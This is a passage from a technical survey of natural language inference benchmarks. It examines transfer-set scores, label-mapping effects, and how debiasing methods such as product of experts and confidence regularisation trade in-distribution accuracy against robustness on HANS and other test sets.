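On RTE, every model beats the baseline, and RoBERTa large does so by more than 30 points. The scores also look good compared with those from the first five RTE competitions, where the median entry scored between 56% and 62%, according to Marelli and colleagues.

On SICK, eight of the ten models do worse than a program that always answers "neutral". XLNet large and RoBERTa large do better by less than one point (fewer than 50 pairs), which could be chance. More training data hardly helped RoBERTa large, which reached 57.9% when Liu and colleagues trained it on four NLI datasets with 1.35 million pairs in total.

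The comparison shows that an accuracy of 57% is no evidence of skill by itself, though it doesn't mean that RoBERTa answers "neutral" to everything. A model could recognise most of SICK's entailments and contradictions, mislabel as many neutral pairs, and end up with the same accuracy as always answering "neutral". Accuracy for each label would be much more informative here, as it was for HANS.

The systems in the original 2014 SICK competition did far better, with a median score of 77.1% and a winning score of 84.6%. Their methods were much weaker than RoBERTa, but their makers could train them on the other half of SICK. RoBERTa large trails the winner by 27 points. It's hard to believe that it is that much worse at understanding simple captions, so most of the gap must come from what a model learns from labelled SICK pairs.

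On SciTail, the six pretrained models beat the baseline by 6 to 13 points, while the other four fall at least 30 points below it. Those four scores need an explanation, because a model could do better by guessing.

### One set of answers, two scores

A model trained on MNLI predicts one of three labels, but RTE and SciTail have only two. Researchers therefore need a *label mapping*, a rule for converting the model's predictions into the test set's labels. For RTE, as for HANS, Liu and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailment". For SciTail, whose labels are "entailment" and "neutral", they used no mapping, so a prediction of "contradiction" was always wrong. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead counted "contradiction" as "neutral".

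An invented example with ten pairs, four entailed and six neutral, shows how much this can matter:

| Correct label | The model's answers | Right without mapping | Right if "contradiction" counts as "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (4 pairs) | 3 entailment, 1 neutral | 3 | 3 |
| Neutral (6 pairs) | 2 neutral, 3 contradiction, 1 entailment | 2 | 5 |
| All 10 pairs | | 5 (50%) | 8 (80%) |

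Always answering "neutral" would score 60%. The same ten answers score below that baseline under one rule and well above it under the other. Neither rule is obviously unfair. A model that labels two unrelated sentences a contradiction has made a mistake, but its answer correctly implies that the premise doesn't support the hypothesis, and SciTail was designed to test only whether it does.

Published scores suggest that the effect on real data is large. Liu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa base on SNLI alone, and it scored 49.6% on SciTail without mapping. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI, and it scored 67.6% with mapping. RoBERTa is usually the better model, so BERT's 18-point lead probably comes mostly from the mapping. SNLI would make the problem worse than MNLI does, because its contradictions often describe a different scene, which teaches a model to answer "contradiction"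 when two sentences are barely related.

The mapping could in principle also account for the whole shortfall in InferSent's 24.7% score. If Liu and colleagues used the standard test set of 2,126 pairs, InferSent got about 525 right and 1,601 wrong. Only 1,284 pairs are neutral, so at most 1,284 of the errors can be "contradiction" answers to neutral pairs. At least 317 errors must therefore be on entailed pairs, where a mapping wouldn't help. Counting "contradiction" as "neutral" could have raised the score to as much as 85%.

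However, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI and got 64.3% on SciTail with mapping. For the mapping alone to explain the gap between that figure and 24.7%, InferSent would have to answer "contradiction" on about two thirds of SciTail's neutral pairs, which would be strange. The mapping also can't explain why the same model scored 25.4% on SICK, which has all three labels and needs no mapping.

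Other researchers' results point to a software problem. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) also trained ESIM on MNLI and got 47.9% on SICK, where Liu and colleagues got 25.1%. Their model with the same basic design as InferSent got 54.1%, compared with Liu and colleagues' 25.4%. Belinkov and colleagues had reported 25.6% on SICK for an InferSent trained on SNLI. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues later corrected several errors in that team's code, including some in how it prepared the test sets, and got 54.1% with the corrected version.

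Swapping the numerical codes for "neutral" and "contradiction" would produce this pattern. The swap would leave RTE scores unchanged, because both answers count as "not entailment" there, and the four older models do score normally on RTE. On SICK and unmapped SciTail, it would turn correct "neutral" answers into errors. It would also fit the results of Belinkov and colleagues, whose InferSent did badly on SICK but got 58.1% on SciTail, where they used a mapping. This explanation is a guess, but the older models' scores on SICK and SciTail are too doubtful to support any conclusion about inference. They also lower those models' averages over the four sets to around 30, against 58 for BERT base, so the averages exaggerate how much pretraining helped.

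A change in training can look better than it is when the starting score is low. One debiasing method that Belinkov and colleagues tried raised their model's SICK score by 31 points, but only to 56.75%, which a model can get by always answering "neutral".

### What counts as a contradiction in SICK

The more credible SICK scores, in the fifties, are still no better than the baseline. To see why, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked at some of the pairs that models got wrong. In one, the premise describes a young child running over fallen leaves, and the hypothesis describes a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. BERT, trained on SNLI, answered "contradiction", but the SICK label is "neutral". As with the boats in the Pacific and the Atlantic, the right answer depends on whether the two sentences describe the same scene, and SNLI's writers usually assumed that they did.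 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that SICK has a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the one in logic.

They printed nine complete examples of BERT's errors on SICK, and in four of them BERT answered "contradiction" to a neutral pair. Several of the others are plain failures of inference. BERT didn't recognise that "There is no one typing" contradicts "Someone is typing on a keyboard", or that a tan dog catching a tennis ball is a dog with a tan coat catching a tennis ball. Nine examples are too few to estimate how much the labelling convention and bad inference each contribute to the shortfall, but both clearly do.

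SICK also applies its own convention inconsistently. Among the same examples, a pair about a cowboy and a cowgirl riding round a barrel is labelled neutral, presumably because the sentences could describe two different riders. But a pair about a blond child and a dark-haired child going down a slide is labelled a contradiction, although those sentences could just as well describe two different children. A model that applies either convention consistently will get one of these pairs wrong.

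Kalouli and colleagues, who re-annotated parts of SICK by hand from 2017 onwards, found another sign of the same confusion. In some pairs, annotators had labeled the first sentence as contradicting the second, but the second as neutral toward the first. Both labels can't be right if a contradiction means that the two sentences can't both be true. The researchers traced many of these cases to disagreement among annotators about whether the two sentences referred to the same people and events. Such errors limit the score that even a perfect reasoner could reach, and they add noise to small differences between models.

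### Training on one set and testing on another

SNLI and MNLI allow a cleaner comparison, because workers wrote both under nearly the same instructions and with the same three labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on each dataset and tested them on the other, and accuracy still fell for all six. Across all their experiments, including those on SICK, accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points.

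They measured each drop from the model's score on test data from the dataset it was trained on. For example, BERT trained on MNLI scored 84.0% on MNLI and 80.4% on SNLI, a drop of 3.6 points. But SNLI is the easier test, and BERT trained on SNLI scored 90.4% on it, so training on MNLI instead lowered the SNLI score by 10 points. The table gives both measures for BERT and for BiLSTM-max, which resembles InferSent.

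| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Below its score on its own data | Below the same model trained for this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MNLI | SNLI | 80.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| BERT | SNLI | MNLI | 75.5 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| BiLSTM-max | MNLI | SNLI | 63.8 | 9.3 | 22.3 |
| BiLSTM-max | SNLI | MNLI | 55.7 | 30.4 | 17.4 |

The two measures lead to opposite conclusions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noted that models trained on MNLI lose less when tested on SNLI than the reverse, and inferred that training on many genres helps. Compared with a model trained for the target test, however, all six models lose more going from MNLI to SNLI than from SNLI to MNLI. This second measure removes the effect of the tests' differing difficulty, but a model trained on SNLI has also learned to exploit SNLI's artefacts, so some of the 10-point gap between the two BERTs may not reflect better inference.

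The same comparison on SICK gives little reason to prefer either training set. The six models scored between 53.1% and 56.9% after training on SNLI and between 47.9% and 55.0% after training on MNLI. BERT trained on both datasets reached 59.1%, the best result in the study but only about two points above always answering "neutral". SNLI and SICK both use image captions, so similar topics and sentence styles weren't enough for the models to transfer well.

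Topic can still affect the choice between training sets. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, RoBERTa base scored two points higher on SICK when trained on SNLI's captions than when trained on MNLI's mixed genres, but eight points lower on RTE. Someone who tested on only one of these sets could therefore pick a training set that does worse on the other.

### Shortcuts that also work on the transfer sets

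An artefact in a transfer set can raise a model's score only if the model learned to use it from its training data. Poliak and colleagues beat SciTail's majority baseline with a hypothesis-only model, but they had trained that model on SciTail's own labels. A model trained on MNLI was not trained on examples showing which kinds of science statement tend to go with which label, so those cues may not raise its score.

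Word overlap is different, because higher overlap points to entailment in much the same way across datasets. In SciTail, the premise contains on average 67% of the hypothesis's words when the pair is an entailment and 48% when it is neutral, again excluding common words. Khot and colleagues concluded from this that overlap is not an easy way to score well. But they also trained a 20-parameter model whose only inputs were the numbers of words and short word sequences the two sentences shared, and it scored 70.6% on the test set, ten points above the baseline and higher than BERT scores after training on MNLI.

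A model that has learned from MNLI to answer "entailment" when overlap is high can therefore use that rule to do well on SciTail, even though the rule produces errors on HANS. If debiasing weakens the rule, the HANS score should rise, but the SciTail score could fall. SICK contains more pairs on which the rule fails, such as the one with a turtle hunting for fish and a fish hunting for a turtle. A simple overlap measure scored 56.2% on SICK, no better than always answering "neutral".

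SICK has a negation shortcut instead. One team in the 2014 competition reported that it could detect 86.4% of the contradictions just by looking for negative words. The shortcut arose because Marelli and colleagues had often created opposites by adding "not" or "there is no", and they regarded it as a weakness to fix in future versions. MNLI's contradictions also contain many negations, so a model trained on MNLI could use the same shortcut on SICK and get some answers right because of it. It wouldn't always work. When the premise described a man in a purple hat operating a video camera and the hypothesis was that no man with a camera is studying the subject, BERT answered "contradiction", but the SICK label is "neutral".

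Belinkov and colleagues found that their debiasing methods helped most on test sets whose hypothesis cues differed from those in the training data, or which had no noticeable cues. This would be expected if shared artefacts raise some transfer scores, because a model that stops using those artefacts loses the advantage they give on test sets that contain them.

A transfer score reflects skill at inference, but also familiarity with the topic, agreement about what the labels mean, and any shortcuts the two datasets share. Comparing two models on the same test set, with the same training data and label mapping, removes some of these other influences, but not the effect of a general shift in how often a model gives each label. BERT base scores 54.2% on SICK. If a new training method only made it answer "neutral" more often, its score could rise by two and a half points, to what a model would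 get by always answering "neutral", without any improvement at inference.

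## Debiasing methods and their cost in in-distribution accuracy

Most debiasing methods for NLI change how much a model learns from each training pair. They rely on a bias-only model, a classifier that is given only the shortcut features. For annotation artefacts, this is usually a hypothesis-only model. For word overlap, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a small network whose inputs record whether each of the three HANS heuristics applies and how similar the two sentences' words are. If the bias-only model confidently predicts the right label for a pair, the shortcut is enough to label that pair, so the main model should learn less from it. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model and test the main model alone.

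### Three ways to discount easy pairs

The ordinary training loss on a pair is −log m(y), where m(y) is the probability the main model gives the right label y. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Let b(y) be the probability the bias-only model gives the same label.

*Reweighting* multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the probability a bias-only model assigns to the correct label. *Debiased focal loss*, proposed by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, raises this weight to a power γ (gamma). Setting γ to 0 gives the ordinary loss, setting it to 1 gives reweighting, and higher values discount easy pairs more steeply. A *product of experts* multiplies the main and bias-only models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products to sum to 1, and applies the ordinary loss to the result.

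Suppose the bias-only model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), perhaps because the two sentences share all their words, and the main model gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying the probabilities for each label gives 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, or about (0.89, 0.07, 0.04) after rescaling to sum to 1. The table shows each method's loss when the correct label is entailment, as the shortcut suggests, and when it is neutral.

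| Method | Loss on one pair | Right label is entailment | Right label is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log m(y) | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Reweighting | −(1 − b(y)) log m(y) | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | −(1 − b(y))² log m(y) | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Product of experts | −log [b(y)m(y) / Σ b(k)m(k)] | 0.12 | 2.71 |

With γ = 2, the focal weights are 0.04 for entailment and 0.81 for neutral. All three methods greatly reduce the pair's influence when the shortcut works, but they differ more when it fails. Reweighting and focal loss can only reduce a pair's influence, because their weights never exceed 1, whereas the product of experts can increase it. Training raises the right label's score in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 1. For the neutral pair, that shortfall is 0.70 in ordinary training and 0.93 in the product, so the product gives the main model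 a stronger correction.

The methods also treat an easy pair differently when the main model gets it wrong. If the main model had given entailment a probability of only 0.05, the focal loss weight would still be 0.04, and the model would learn almost nothing from its mistake. In a product of experts, the combined probability of entailment would be about 0.3, so the model would still receive most of the usual correction.

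### Why ignoring a shortcut costs accuracy

Because the ordinary test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, using a shortcut is a good policy there. Bayes' rule makes the cost of giving it up more precise. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, divide the evidence in a pair into the shortcut and everything else, and assume that the two are independent once the label is known. It follows that

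P(label | all the evidence) ∝ P(label | shortcut) × P(other evidence | label).

Ordinary training teaches a model to approximate the left-hand side. In a product of experts, the bias-only model already supplies the first factor on the right, so the main model only has to learn the second. Testing the main model alone then amounts to dropping the first factor. (Real shortcuts are not fully independent of the other evidence, so this is an idealisation.)

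An invented example shows how debiasing can lower in-distribution accuracy. Suppose that 60% of training pairs with "not" in the hypothesis are contradictions, 20% are neutral and 20% are entailed. For some of these pairs, the rest of the evidence supports neutral, contradiction and entailment in the ratio 5:4:1. Combining this ratio with the label frequencies gives contradiction a probability of 67% and neutral 28%. On test data with the same distribution, a model that uses the shortcut answers "contradiction" for these pairs and is right 67% of the time, while a debiased model answers "neutral" and is right 28% of the time. On a test set where "not" is equally common with every label, the debiased model would be right on 50% of these pairs and the other model on 40%.

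If the rest of the evidence had favoured neutral by 50 to 1, both models would have predicted "neutral" and debiasing would not have reduced accuracy. Debiasing therefore reduces accuracy on pairs where a model's other evidence is indecisive, and a model that extracts more evidence from the sentences should lose less accuracy.

He and colleagues, whose method is a product of experts trained in two stages, give another reason for the loss: discounting easy pairs leaves the model with less data to learn from. A bias-only model may also discount pairs that it solved by legitimate means, and an experiment with a planted shortcut shows how this matters. He and colleagues put a label word at the start of every SNLI hypothesis, as in "contradiction and ...". The word gave the right label at a chosen rate in training and was otherwise random, while in the test it was always random.

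When the rate was 90%, models with ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy, while models debiased with a hypothesis-only model lost at most about 5. But the debiased models started from a lower accuracy, because the hypothesis-only model had also learned useful features of hypotheses, and debiasing gave the main model less training signal for those features. When the bias-only model used only the planted word, debiasing beat ordinary training across the range. At a rate of 100%, no method could work, because the planted word solved every training pair and left the debiased model nothing to learn from.

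### The trade-off on SNLI

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured how much in-distribution accuracy debiasing loses on SNLI, using a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model. They tested BERT and the older, weaker InferSent on the full test set and on its hard split, which contains about a third of the pairs. Accuracy on the remaining "easy" pairs can be calculated from these two results to within about a point.

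| Model | Training | Full test | Hard pairs | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.5 | 80.5 | 95 |
| BERT | Product of experts | 90.1 | 82.2 | 94 |
| BERT | Debiased focal loss | 89.6 | 83.0 | 93 |
| InferSent | Ordinary | 84.2 | 68.9 | 92 |
| InferSent | Product of experts | 80.4 | 73.7 | 84 |
| InferSent | Debiased focal loss | 73.5 | 73.1 | 74 |

Focal loss made InferSent about equally accurate on easy and hard pairs, but mainly by making it worse on the easy ones. It lost about nine easy pairs for every hard pair it gained. This is weak evidence that InferSent stopped relying on artefacts, because the easy pairs are correctly labelled and a model that used the meaning of both sentences would still get them right. The product of experts did slightly better than focal loss on the hard pairs and lost far fewer easy ones, perhaps because it keeps correcting the main model's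 mistakes on easy pairs.

BERT did much better, losing about two easy pairs for each hard pair it gained. On MNLI, where hypotheses reveal less about the label, debiasing BERT with a product of experts left its accuracy on the mismatched test set at 83.5% and raised its accuracy on the hard pairs from 75.8% to 76.8%. InferSent still lost about four points on the mismatched development set.

The exponent γ sets how far a model moves along this trade-off. A pair for which b(y) is 0.1 counts 4.5 times as much as one for which it is 0.8 when γ = 1, 20 times as much when γ = 2, and 91 times as much when γ = 3. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues increased γ for InferSent, accuracy on the full SNLI test fell steadily, while accuracy on the hard pairs rose over a wide range of values. BERT showed a similar pattern. When they used focal loss against word overlap instead, raising γ from 2 to 3 lowered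 BERT's accuracy by 1.2 points on MNLI and raised it by 2.7 on HANS. A single pair of scores for focal loss therefore describes one setting of γ, and another setting could show a larger or smaller loss of in-distribution accuracy.

Lower in-distribution accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain elsewhere. Belinkov and colleagues had earlier tried to remove hypothesis-only information from a model's sentence representations. Their two methods lowered InferSent's accuracy to 83.6% and 78.3% on the full SNLI test, and to 66.3% and 55.6% on the hard pairs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues think the removed features included information the task requires. The word "not" is a shortcut in SNLI, but a model also needs it to judge a negated sentence.

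### Weaker models lose more

He et al. ran the broadest test of how the loss of in-distribution accuracy depends on the model. They trained BERT, ESIM and DAM on MNLI, pairing each with three bias-only models in turn. The first used only the hypothesis. The second used hand-chosen features, such as which words the sentences share, whether there is a negation and how their lengths differ. The third used all the words of both sentences but not their order. The table gives accuracy on the matched development set.

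| Bias-only model | Its own accuracy | BERT | ESIM | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 84.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 |
| Hypothesis only | 52.5 | 84.3 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| Hand-chosen features | 65.4 | 81.7 | 68.9 | 58.8 |
| All words, no order | 66.1 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 56.3 |

In every row, BERT loses the least accuracy and DAM the most, as the derivation predicts. DAM ignores word order, so it can learn little that the bias-only model in the last row hasn't already captured. More accurate bias-only models also lower in-distribution accuracy more, partly because they discount more pairs and partly because the words of two sentences carry much real information about whether one follows from the other. Calling everything such a model can solve "bias" overstates how much of MNLI depends on shortcuts.

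He et al. also tried deleting every training pair that the bias-only model classified correctly. Using the hypothesis-only model for this reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 65.5%. Using the bag-of-words model reduced DAM's accuracy to 26.8%, well below the 35.4% it would get by always predicting the most frequent label. Less data alone wouldn't push a model below that baseline. Deleting the pairs on which a cue works leaves those on which it fails, so the model probably learns to associate the cue with the wrong label. Excessive discounting can have a milder form of the same effect.

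### Confidence regularisation

If debiasing methods lower in-distribution accuracy because the model learns too little from easy pairs, a method that still used those pairs might avoid the loss. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) proposed *confidence regularisation*, which keeps every pair in training but teaches the model to be less confident about the easy ones.

The method first trains a "teacher" model in the ordinary way and records its probability t(k) for each label k on every training pair. It then flattens these probabilities according to how well the shortcut solves the pair:

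s(k) = t(k)^(1 − b(y)) / Σ t(j)^(1 − b(y)).

A second model of the same design learns to reproduce the flattened probabilities s, which equal the teacher's when b(y) is 0 and are the same for every label when b(y) is 1. If the teacher gives an entailed pair the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and b(y) is 0.8, the new targets are about (0.47, 0.28, 0.24). Entailment still has the highest probability, so the model still learns to predict it, but no longer learns to be nearly certain. This makes it easier for other evidence in a new sentence pair to override the shortcut's answer.

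Utama and colleagues trained BERT this way against word overlap. Over five runs, its average accuracy on the matched MNLI development set stayed at 84.3%, and its HANS score rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, a gain of 8 points, though the paper's text gives it as 7. A product of experts did equally well on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the matched MNLI test. Part of the gain was unrelated to the shortcut, because training the second model on the teacher's unaltered probabilities also raised the HANS score, to 64.4%.

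When used against hypothesis artefacts, the method raised accuracy on the hard part of the matched MNLI test by 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on the full test by 0.5, although accuracy on the development set rose slightly. The product of experts raised accuracy more on the hard part, by 3.0 points, but also lowered it more on the full test, by 1.8.

The method also needs enough training pairs that the shortcut can't solve. Utama and colleagues tried it on a dataset where the task is to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. Word overlap alone solved almost 80% of the training pairs, and the bias-only model gave the right answer a probability above 0.8 in 53% of those pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the targets were therefore nearly flat, and in-distribution accuracy fell.

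Utama and colleagues also warn that a method which gains on HANS but loses on the more varied MNLI test may be "simply biasing models to other directions". They argue that a model with better reasoning should stay accurate on clear cases that it used to get right, even if a shortcut also solves them.

Most of the errors behind the product-of-experts model's lost accuracy on MNLI were on pairs that the shortcut could solve. Multiplying the bias-only model's predictions back in at test time restored the lost accuracy, but it also brought back the poor HANS score. This is expected from Bayes' rule, because the multiplication puts back the factor that debiasing had removed. The result also means that the main model had not learned enough from the rest of the sentence to solve those pairs without the bias-only model.

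### When nobody has named the shortcut

All these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tried to remove this requirement in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. They noticed that BERT picks up easy cues early in training. When they planted an artificial cue in part of MNLI, BERT soon scored 100% on pairs where the cue was right and almost 0% where it was wrong, and only later learned anything else. They therefore used a second copy of BERT as their bias-only model, training it for three passes over 2,000 MNLI pairs.

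A bias-only model that isn't limited to word overlap reduces accuracy more, because it classifies more pairs as easy and debiasing then discounts more of the data. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4% with reweighting. With a product of experts it fell to 80.7%, 2.2 points lower than when the bias-only model targeted only word overlap. Confidence regularisation again did best, at 83.9%.

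To recover some of the loss, Utama and colleagues gradually weakened the discount during training. The product of experts gained 1.2 points on MNLI but lost 1.7 on HANS. In a test on the question pairs, removing the discount completely by the end of training returned the model to its original behaviour. A model can evidently pick up a shortcut late in training, so starting with the hard pairs doesn't protect it permanently.

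### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report debiasing with little or no loss of in-distribution accuracy. Most of them test models no larger than BERT, so they refine the findings from 2020 but provide little evidence about the large models now in use.

In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) apply the discount to individual words. They train BERT on MNLI and use its gradients to find the three words in each pair that most affect its prediction. They then hide those words in some pairs, more often where a small classifier given only the three words is confident. The debiased model learns the labels as usual, but an added loss term penalises differences between its predictions with and without the hidden words. Its accuracy on the mismatched MNLI development set stayed at 84.5%, while its score on hard pairs rose from 77.0% to 78.8% and its HANS score from 62.4% to 68.6%.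 When Li and colleagues hid the three words in every pair, MNLI accuracy fell to 83.9% and the gains were smaller, because some influential words are necessary for the inference.

Whether the method identifies shortcuts is less clear. The small classifier was right on 97% of MNLI pairs, far more than any hypothesis-only model, and shortcuts are unlikely to solve nearly all of MNLI. The classifier receives BERT's internal vectors for the three words, which also encode the surrounding sentences, so its confidence may largely reflect BERT's own confidence.

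Training time may also account for part of the HANS gain. Li and colleagues trained their debiased model for 12 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. Min and colleagues note that training BERT for more than 10 passes without debiasing considerably improves its HANS score in all the settings they tried. A fair comparison would give ordinary BERT the same 12 passes.

*UNMASK* tests more carefully whether a model uses a suspected shortcut. A language model proposes candidate shortcuts as short programs that can check any sentence pair, and statistical tests select those that predict labels in MNLI. Another language model then rewrites pairs to remove the cue without changing the correct label. If the classifier becomes less likely to give the label associated with the cue, it was relying on the cue. BERT relied on nine of the ten final candidates and RoBERTa on six. This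 matters for the trade-off between robustness and in-distribution accuracy, because removing a cue that a model doesn't use can't make it more robust. In a sentiment task where none of the candidates passed the rewriting test, debiasing against them didn't help.

The smallest recent test is Mathew (2026), *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*. The SNLI accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter encoder, fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of pairs on which it agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

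The method is a kind of reweighting, despite the paper's title. Each pair's weight depends on how confident the hypothesis-only model is, whether or not its prediction is right. In the worked example above, the entailed pair and the neutral pair would get the same weight, so the method discounts the counterexamples to a shortcut as much as the pairs the shortcut solves.

The fall in agreement also needs a reference point. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model at a rate equal to the latter's accuracy, which Mathew gives inconsistently as 57.7% and 45.8%. Only the lower figure fits the results. A model with a 10.9% error rate must agree with a 57.7% accurate model on at least 46.8% of pairs, and the reported agreement after debiasing is lower than that. Agreement therefore fell from four points above a perfect model's level to roughly that level, which is a good result.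 However, simple word-counting classifiers reached 67% on SNLI in 2018, so a hypothesis-only model at 45.8% had missed many of the artefacts. Mathew's comparison of debiasing strengths is a simulation and adds no evidence about the trade-off between debiasing and in-distribution accuracy.

Two other papers report higher accuracy on both the ordinary test and a harder one. The method in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) raised MNLI accuracy from 58.9% to 65.3% and HANS accuracy from 54.3% to 71.9%, but the researchers had first deleted the entailed pairs with high word overlap and the contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis from the training data. As in the deletion experiment by He and colleagues, this probably left misleading cues, which would explain the low starting accuracy on MNLI. The MNLI test set no longer matched the training data, so avoiding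 the altered cues could help on both tests. The trade-off applies when the shortcut works equally well in training and testing, so this result doesn't contradict it.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, add new data instead of discounting the old. A large language model writes new hypotheses for existing premises, and the system keeps a hypothesis if the target model gets it wrong and three other language models all agree on its label. The system sorts these errors into groups, such as mistakes with negation or with numbers, and learns which groups are most useful for further training. The reward for each choice is the gain on a robustness set, minus penalties for accuracy lost on the original kind of data and for the amount of new data used. The researchers also mix original pairs into the training data so that the model doesn't forget them.

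Further training on a mix of new pairs and original data raised the accuracy of a RoBERTa-base model already trained on SNLI from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI. Training only on the new pairs raised SNLI accuracy to 90.5%, so about half of the SNLI gain came from mixing in original data. New data can in principle avoid the trade-off between debiasing and in-distribution accuracy, because it can teach a model to use other evidence without making it ignore the shortcut.

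However, the low starting scores are a reason for caution. RoBERTa started at 88.5% on SNLI and 54.7% on MNLI, whereas BERT, usually the weaker model, reached 90.5% on SNLI in experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and 75.5% on MNLI after training on SNLI in those by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. Better training of any kind could therefore have improved this RoBERTa. The 75% on ANLI is surprisingly high, since Nie and colleagues' larger RoBERTa stayed below 50% on the last two rounds even after training on ANLI. Kazoom and colleagues also report gains for four other models. The largest language model among them, Qwen3-0.6B, has 600 million parameters. They didn't test on HANS.

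Li and colleagues leave large language models to future work, and *UNMASK* tests its NLI debiasing on the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Feng and colleagues study prompted language models and also found a trade-off. One existing method, which trains on preferences between answers, reduced bias only with a drop in a general ability score from about 77% to 67%. That score measures a broader range of abilities than accuracy on held-out NLI pairs does. A prompted model never trained on an NLI dataset has no in-distribution NLI test in the strict sense, so how useful a shortcut is to it depends on all the text it learned from.

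## Experiments scored on both suites: where the results agree and disagree

Most debiasing papers test a new method only against the shortcut it targets. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) argues that a method can do well on that test while biasing the model in another way. Several experiments can be used to check for this because they score the same model on both adversarial and transfer sets. The two kinds of score often move in different directions, and sometimes the scores on two adversarial sets disagree.

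### HANS up, transfer down

Liu and colleagues trained BERT base on MNLI and debiased it against three shortcuts in turn: word overlap, hypothesis artefacts and sentence length. For each shortcut they tried reweighting and a product of experts, then combined all three shortcuts in three ways. Length is a weak shortcut, since a classifier given only the lengths of the two sentences gets 41.3% on MNLI, six points above the majority baseline. The transfer average covers RTE, SICK, SciTail and the GLUE diagnostic set.

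| Shortcut targeted | Method | HANS | SNLI-Hard | Transfer average | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 63.8 | 72.2 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Word overlap | Reweighting | 69.2 | 70.9 | 56.8 | 84.2 |
| Word overlap | Product of experts | 71.0 | 71.4 | 56.6 | 82.8 |
| Hypothesis artefacts | Reweighting | 65.7 | 72.6 | 57.5 | 84.3 |
| Hypothesis artefacts | Product of experts | 63.8 | 71.8 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
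| Sentence length | Reweighting | 56.9 | 72.6 | 57.9 | 80.3 |
| Sentence length | Product of experts | 59.5 | 72.3 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| All three | Reweighting, weights multiplied | 54.6 | 71.9 | 57.1 | 84.0 |
| All three | Product of experts | 61.5 | 71.3 | 55.9 | 81.2 |
| All three | Ensemble of the three reweighted models | 72.5 | 72.6 | 58.1 | 84.5 |

The product-of-experts model debiased against word overlap gained 7.2 points on HANS but lost 1.4 points on the transfer average. That average covers four scores, so the total loss was 5.6 points, which might reflect one bad result or four slightly worse ones. Liu and colleagues reported only the average for these models. All eight models trained with a debiased loss did worse on transfer than ordinary BERT, but they were all compared with the same baseline, so a baseline that scored high by chance would produce the same pattern.

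If the fall on transfer is real, general damage to the model doesn't explain it well, because the model reweighted against word overlap lost 1.2 points on transfer while gaining 0.7 on MNLI. A shared shortcut is a better explanation, since high word overlap goes with entailment on SciTail as well as on MNLI. But it can't fully explain the fall, because the product of experts against hypothesis artefacts also lost 1.3 points on transfer, and a model is less likely to benefit from MNLI's artefacts on these test sets.

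Another possibility is that debiased models reject entailment too readily. HANS results by label show how much this can matter. The table averages the per-heuristic results reported by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. It also includes results from *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020), which used a very small version of BERT as the bias-only model, on the theory that a weak model mostly learns shortcuts. The same paper also quotes the scores of an earlier product of experts by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer. All the models in the table are BERT base trained on MNLI.

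| Training | Entailed items | Items not entailed | HANS total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 98.4 | 25.4 | 61.9 |
| Product of experts (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 96.0 | 36.6 | 66.3 |
| Debiased focal loss (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 90.0 | 48.5 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary (Sanh and colleagues) | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| Product of experts (Sanh and colleagues) | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
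| Product of experts plus ordinary loss (Sanh and colleagues) | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |
| Product of experts (Clark and colleagues) | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |

The last two models have the same HANS total, but one still accepts nearly all the true entailments, while the other rejects more than a third of them. Such rejections would lower the second model's accuracy on a transfer set where high overlap usually means entailment.

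This probably helps explain the fall in transfer scores. Liu and colleagues used Clark and colleagues' method, including the output of Clark and colleagues' trained bias-only model, and got nearly the same MNLI accuracy (82.8%, against 83.0%). Their model may well have the same trade-off. This is the most plausible explanation, but it isn't established because they didn't report HANS results by label.

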